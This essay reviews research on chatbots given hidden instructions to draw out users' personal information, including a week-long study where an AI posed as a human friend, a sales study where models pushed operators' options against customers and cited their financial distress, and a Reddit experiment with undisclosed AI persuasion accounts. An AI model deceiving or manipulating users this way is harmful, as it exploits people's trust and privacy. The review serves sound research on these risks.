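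Participants didn't know the study was about privacy, so the topic would not have made them more careful about what they said. But not knowing this would not have made them trust the researchers any less.

People rated the chatbots differently and lied to some more than others. If only trust in the university had mattered, all the chatbots should have received similar ratings. The differences show that people were responding to the particular chatbot they used. That is a good reason to trust the comparisons between chatbots, but it doesn't show that the amounts of personal information people disclosed are realistic.

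The researchers' most interesting reply is that many participants lied about facts the team could already obtain. Prolific held participants' ages and countries, so a false age hid nothing from the researchers. People who gave one evidently weren't treating the chatbot as a trusted part of the university. They may have forgotten about the records, or worried that another company would see the conversation. The researchers confirmed such lies for 40 people, so the setting didn't remove everyone's caution, though the other participants may still have been less cautious than usual.

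*Power of Words* defends its results differently, arguing that its chatbots created trust by being useful and warm rather than relying on existing trust, so even an unknown operator's chatbot could quickly gain people's trust. Its evidence is what participants said about the chatbots, but these participants were all using a university's imitation of ChatGPT. A better test would be to tell half the participants that a university runs the chatbot and the other half that an unfamiliar company does.

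### A real problem and the freedom to leave

In the 502-person trial, participants could choose any topic or start from an example message. Someone who picks an example has nothing at stake and may have little to tell. The woman who wants to retrain as a physiotherapist has a reason to give her salary, and to give it accurately, because a false figure would get her a useless budget. People with real problems may therefore disclose more and lie less than the participants did.

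People who use chatbots in ordinary life are freer to leave than the participants were. Participants had to finish the study to get paid, and one who wanted advice on changing jobs had to repeat the request to keep the chatbot on track. At home, that person could have closed the window and tried another chatbot. Since people expressed discomfort in a third of the conversations with direct chatbots, those chatbots would probably lose the most users. The reciprocal chatbot collected less in the trial, but it might collect more in ordinary use if people stayed with it longer. Of the differences between the trial and ordinary use, this one seems the most likely to change the ranking of the strategies.

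A field experiment gives some support to the idea that friendly features keep people talking. In *AI with Friends?*, Jeong and Jung (2025) worked with a commercial service in South Korea where people chat with AI characters. They randomly assigned several thousand users to receive messages in which the character mentioned "my acquaintance", "my friend" or "my close friend", among other variations. According to their preliminary results, mentioning such ties increased engagement, mainly because people who replied then talked more. Mentioning closer friends did not consistently work better than mentioning more distant ones.

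These people were using a real service and could ignore the message. The reciprocal chatbot's stories about other people were a similar feature, so the experiment suggests that such stories could hold people's attention outside a study. But Jeong and Jung measured engagement, not disclosure. A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to learn about someone, but a user can also talk about a fictional character's friends for an hour without revealing much.

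### What people disclose over many conversations

Zhan and colleagues describe their trial as a snapshot, since each person had only one conversation. Participants in the 84-person study had nine conversations, but all in one session, and each lasted only five or six rounds. A chatbot that someone uses for months could collect more because it has more opportunities, and it could ask about things the person mentioned weeks earlier. But the person might also tire of the questions or start to wonder about them.

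People can reveal a lot to companion chatbots over a longer period, even when the chatbots have no hidden instruction to ask. In the Character.AI study, 237 people donated 4,664 sessions, or about 20 each, with an average of 100 messages per session. Language models classified the sessions by subject and by how much people disclosed. Where disclosure was high, the most common subject was emotional distress (60.8%), while 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. In the 502-person trial, by contrast, people mostly disclosed facts like their age and hobbies.

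The donated conversations probably overstate what a typical user reveals. The supplement to the study's published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, shows that people who reported disclosing more were more likely to donate their conversations. Much of the material was also role-play. In one session classed as dark role-play, for example, a user described having made methamphetamine, presumably as fiction.

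Even so, the contrast suggests that short experiments understate how sensitive the information can become. It also suggests that the operator of a companion chatbot may have little need for a hidden instruction if users already bring up their worst experiences without being asked.

It is less clear that people become easier to influence the longer they use a chatbot. Long-standing Character.AI users used the service more intensively, but people who disliked it had probably already left. In the Korean experiment, the effect of mentioning friends did not vary systematically with the depth of the user's earlier relationship with the character.

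### A week with an AI posing as a person

The best experimental evidence on a longer deception comes from a study of romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers befriend someone over weeks and then persuade them to invest in a fake scheme. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI.

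The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a plan based on real scammers' methods and kept the conversations platonic. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the last day, each partner asked participants to install a harmless app.

| | AI partner | Human partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to install the app | 46% | 18% |
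| Approximate number of people | 10 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

Participants also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. It once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself a second time, but people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but it is fragile. The same people received both requests, so the useful comparison is between those who agreed only to the AI's and those who agreed only to the human's. If all four people who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, these numbers would be six and zero, and an exact test would give

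p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03

If just one of the four had refused the AI, the numbers would be seven and one, and p would rise to 0.07, above the usual threshold. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, citing lack of time or interest, and those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the conversations.

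More importantly, installing an app shows compliance with a request, not disclosure of personal information. A person might install a harmless app to please a friend but refuse to answer an intrusive question, or do the reverse. The researchers also measured trust, but Zhang and Zhu's experiment suggests that trust in a chatbot doesn't necessarily lead to disclosure. The week-long study is evidence that an AI with a hidden purpose can keep up a friendly relationship for seven days, but it doesn't show whether people disclosed more on the seventh day than on the first. The researchers could have measured this, since they logged every message.

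The AI partner also relied on much more than a system prompt. Its software summarized each day's conversation, delayed replies, added typing mistakes and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The chatbots running on Mistral 7B in the 502-person trial typically asked for personal information in the first two or three rounds, then gradually stopped asking and just answered questions. Because a simple chatbot may not keep asking, results from a single conversation can't be multiplied to estimate what it would collect over weeks.

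Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. One said they had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scam team then used this information to decide whether to continue with the target.

The 502-person trial is relevant to fraud because its chatbots mostly collected, in one short conversation, the kind of everyday facts that scammers use to choose their victims. However, scammers get these facts through human workers. All 34 people interviewed about AI between late 2024 and 2025 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. None reported that AI had fully replaced workers in the trust-building stage, and insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper.

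### Commercial models in 2024

The 502-person trial used only openly available models, but Zhan and colleagues had compared these models' replies with GPT-4o's. They gave every model the same system prompts and the same invented messages about business, medical and everyday problems. The Llama and Mistral replies were very similar to GPT-4o's in meaning, emotional tone and how well they fit the context.

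This is good evidence that GPT-4o would have followed such instructions in 2024, but weaker evidence that people would have told it as much personal information. Two chatbots can give similar replies to invented messages and still differ over a long conversation, where one may remember more or ask better questions. Zhan and colleagues say that future research should confirm the result on commercial models.

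The results of the 84-person study partly apply outside the experiment, because GPT-4o, a commercial model, wrote every reply. It followed an operator's instructions to ask people for phone numbers and passwords, and some people answered. The study can't show how much those instructions increased disclosure, since it had no benign chatbot for comparison.

Zhan and colleagues also asked participants whether they would share the same information with a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT. Participants, including those who had talked to the instructed chatbots, said they would be about as willing to. This makes it less likely that they disclosed things only because a university was running the experiment. But they had just disclosed the information when they were asked, and few would want to say that they had been careless. Some had also given false answers, and would presumably give ChatGPT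 the same ones.

### Would current models follow the instruction?

Models have become better at conversation since 2024, which should make a chatbot instructed to collect personal information more effective. Developers have also trained models to refuse more kinds of misuse, so newer models could refuse the instruction. There appears to be no published test of whether the commercial models of late 2026 follow or refuse a hidden instruction of this kind.

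The closest test concerns sales. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, such as whether an airline customer should take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told it in the system prompt to get the customer to choose the other one.

| Models | Replies that pushed the operator's option |
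| --- | --- |
| Nine openly available models, no hidden goal | 13.9% |
| The same nine models, with the goal | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the goal | 66.9% |
| Three Gemini models, with the goal | 86.5–91.4% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, with the goal | 2.1% or less |

The 15 models behaved too differently for any general statement about current models to be accurate. Google's Gemini models nearly always did what the operator wanted, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never did. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1-mini usually complied, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour between models. None of the 15 models came from Anthropic.

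The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues offered the nine open models 100 points for success and told them to consider what the customer wanted and feared, the rate rose from 54.1% to 69.3%, but GPT-6.1-sol stayed at or below 2.1% with every wording. Whether the models in the 502-person trial complied also depended on the wording, so a proper test of current models would have to try several versions of the instruction.

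The sales results can't replace such a test. Recommending a voucher to someone who needs the cash is clearly against that person's interests, while asking what they earn may be necessary to give good advice. A model could refuse to recommend the voucher but readily ask about income. It could also do the reverse, if its developer had trained it to sell an operator's products but to be careful with personal data.

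The study does show one way an operator could use what people disclose. Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the operator's option. In the airline example, a model that had recommended the refund told a customer to take the voucher, and gave the customer's very tight finances as the reason.

Zhan and colleagues published what others need to rebuild their chatbots, so researchers could run them on current models with invented users instead of participants and count how often each model asks for personal information. This would show which models still follow the instruction to seek it, but not how much real users would disclose.

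Refusals would protect only the people who use those models. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3 in 2024 can still run it, and later improvements in safety training don't affect that copy. The trial's results are not out of date for chatbots built on such models.

### Why a fully realistic test is hard to run

In a fully realistic test, researchers would take a chatbot that people already use for real problems, secretly instruct it to draw out personal information, and monitor what users told it over several months. The users would not have agreed to take part. Some would disclose illnesses, debts or affairs, and the researchers would hold information that could seriously harm those users if it leaked. Telling them about the experiment afterwards would not undo the disclosure.

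A University of Zurich team chose realism over consent in an experiment on Reddit, described in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team ran undisclosed AI accounts on a debating forum and posted about 1,500 comments to try to change people's minds. The researchers used language models to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored some of the comments to these traits. They contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment was over.

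Reddit's chief legal officer called the persuasion experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the paper disappeared from public view. The experiment's software inferred personal information instead of asking for it. A secret test of elicitation would probably cause more anger, because it would try to get that information from people directly.

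The realistic experiment also produced little usable evidence. The moderators released the AI's comments, but the archive doesn't show which comments were personalized or which model wrote each one. So Jaidka and Ahmed could describe the tactics used in the comments but couldn't compare the experiment's conditions.

Most of the other studies' limitations come from precautions against this kind of harm, each of which made the experiments less realistic. Zhan and colleagues used open models on their own computers to protect people's data. Gressel and colleagues stopped after a week to limit emotional attachment, asked volunteers to install a harmless app instead of sending money, screened them for distress and had staff check the conversations twice a day.

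A study that users consent to could close some of the gap. Regular users of a chatbot could agree that at some point in the next six months it might have a hidden goal, which they would learn about at the end. Researchers would randomize who got the hidden goal and when. The Character.AI researchers had a browser extension that processed people's conversations on their own computers and let them remove sensitive parts before donating. A similar tool could count disclosures on the user's computer and send researchers only the totals. Participants would be a little more guarded than usual, at least at first, but they would bring their own problems to a chatbot they had chosen and could stop using it whenever they liked.
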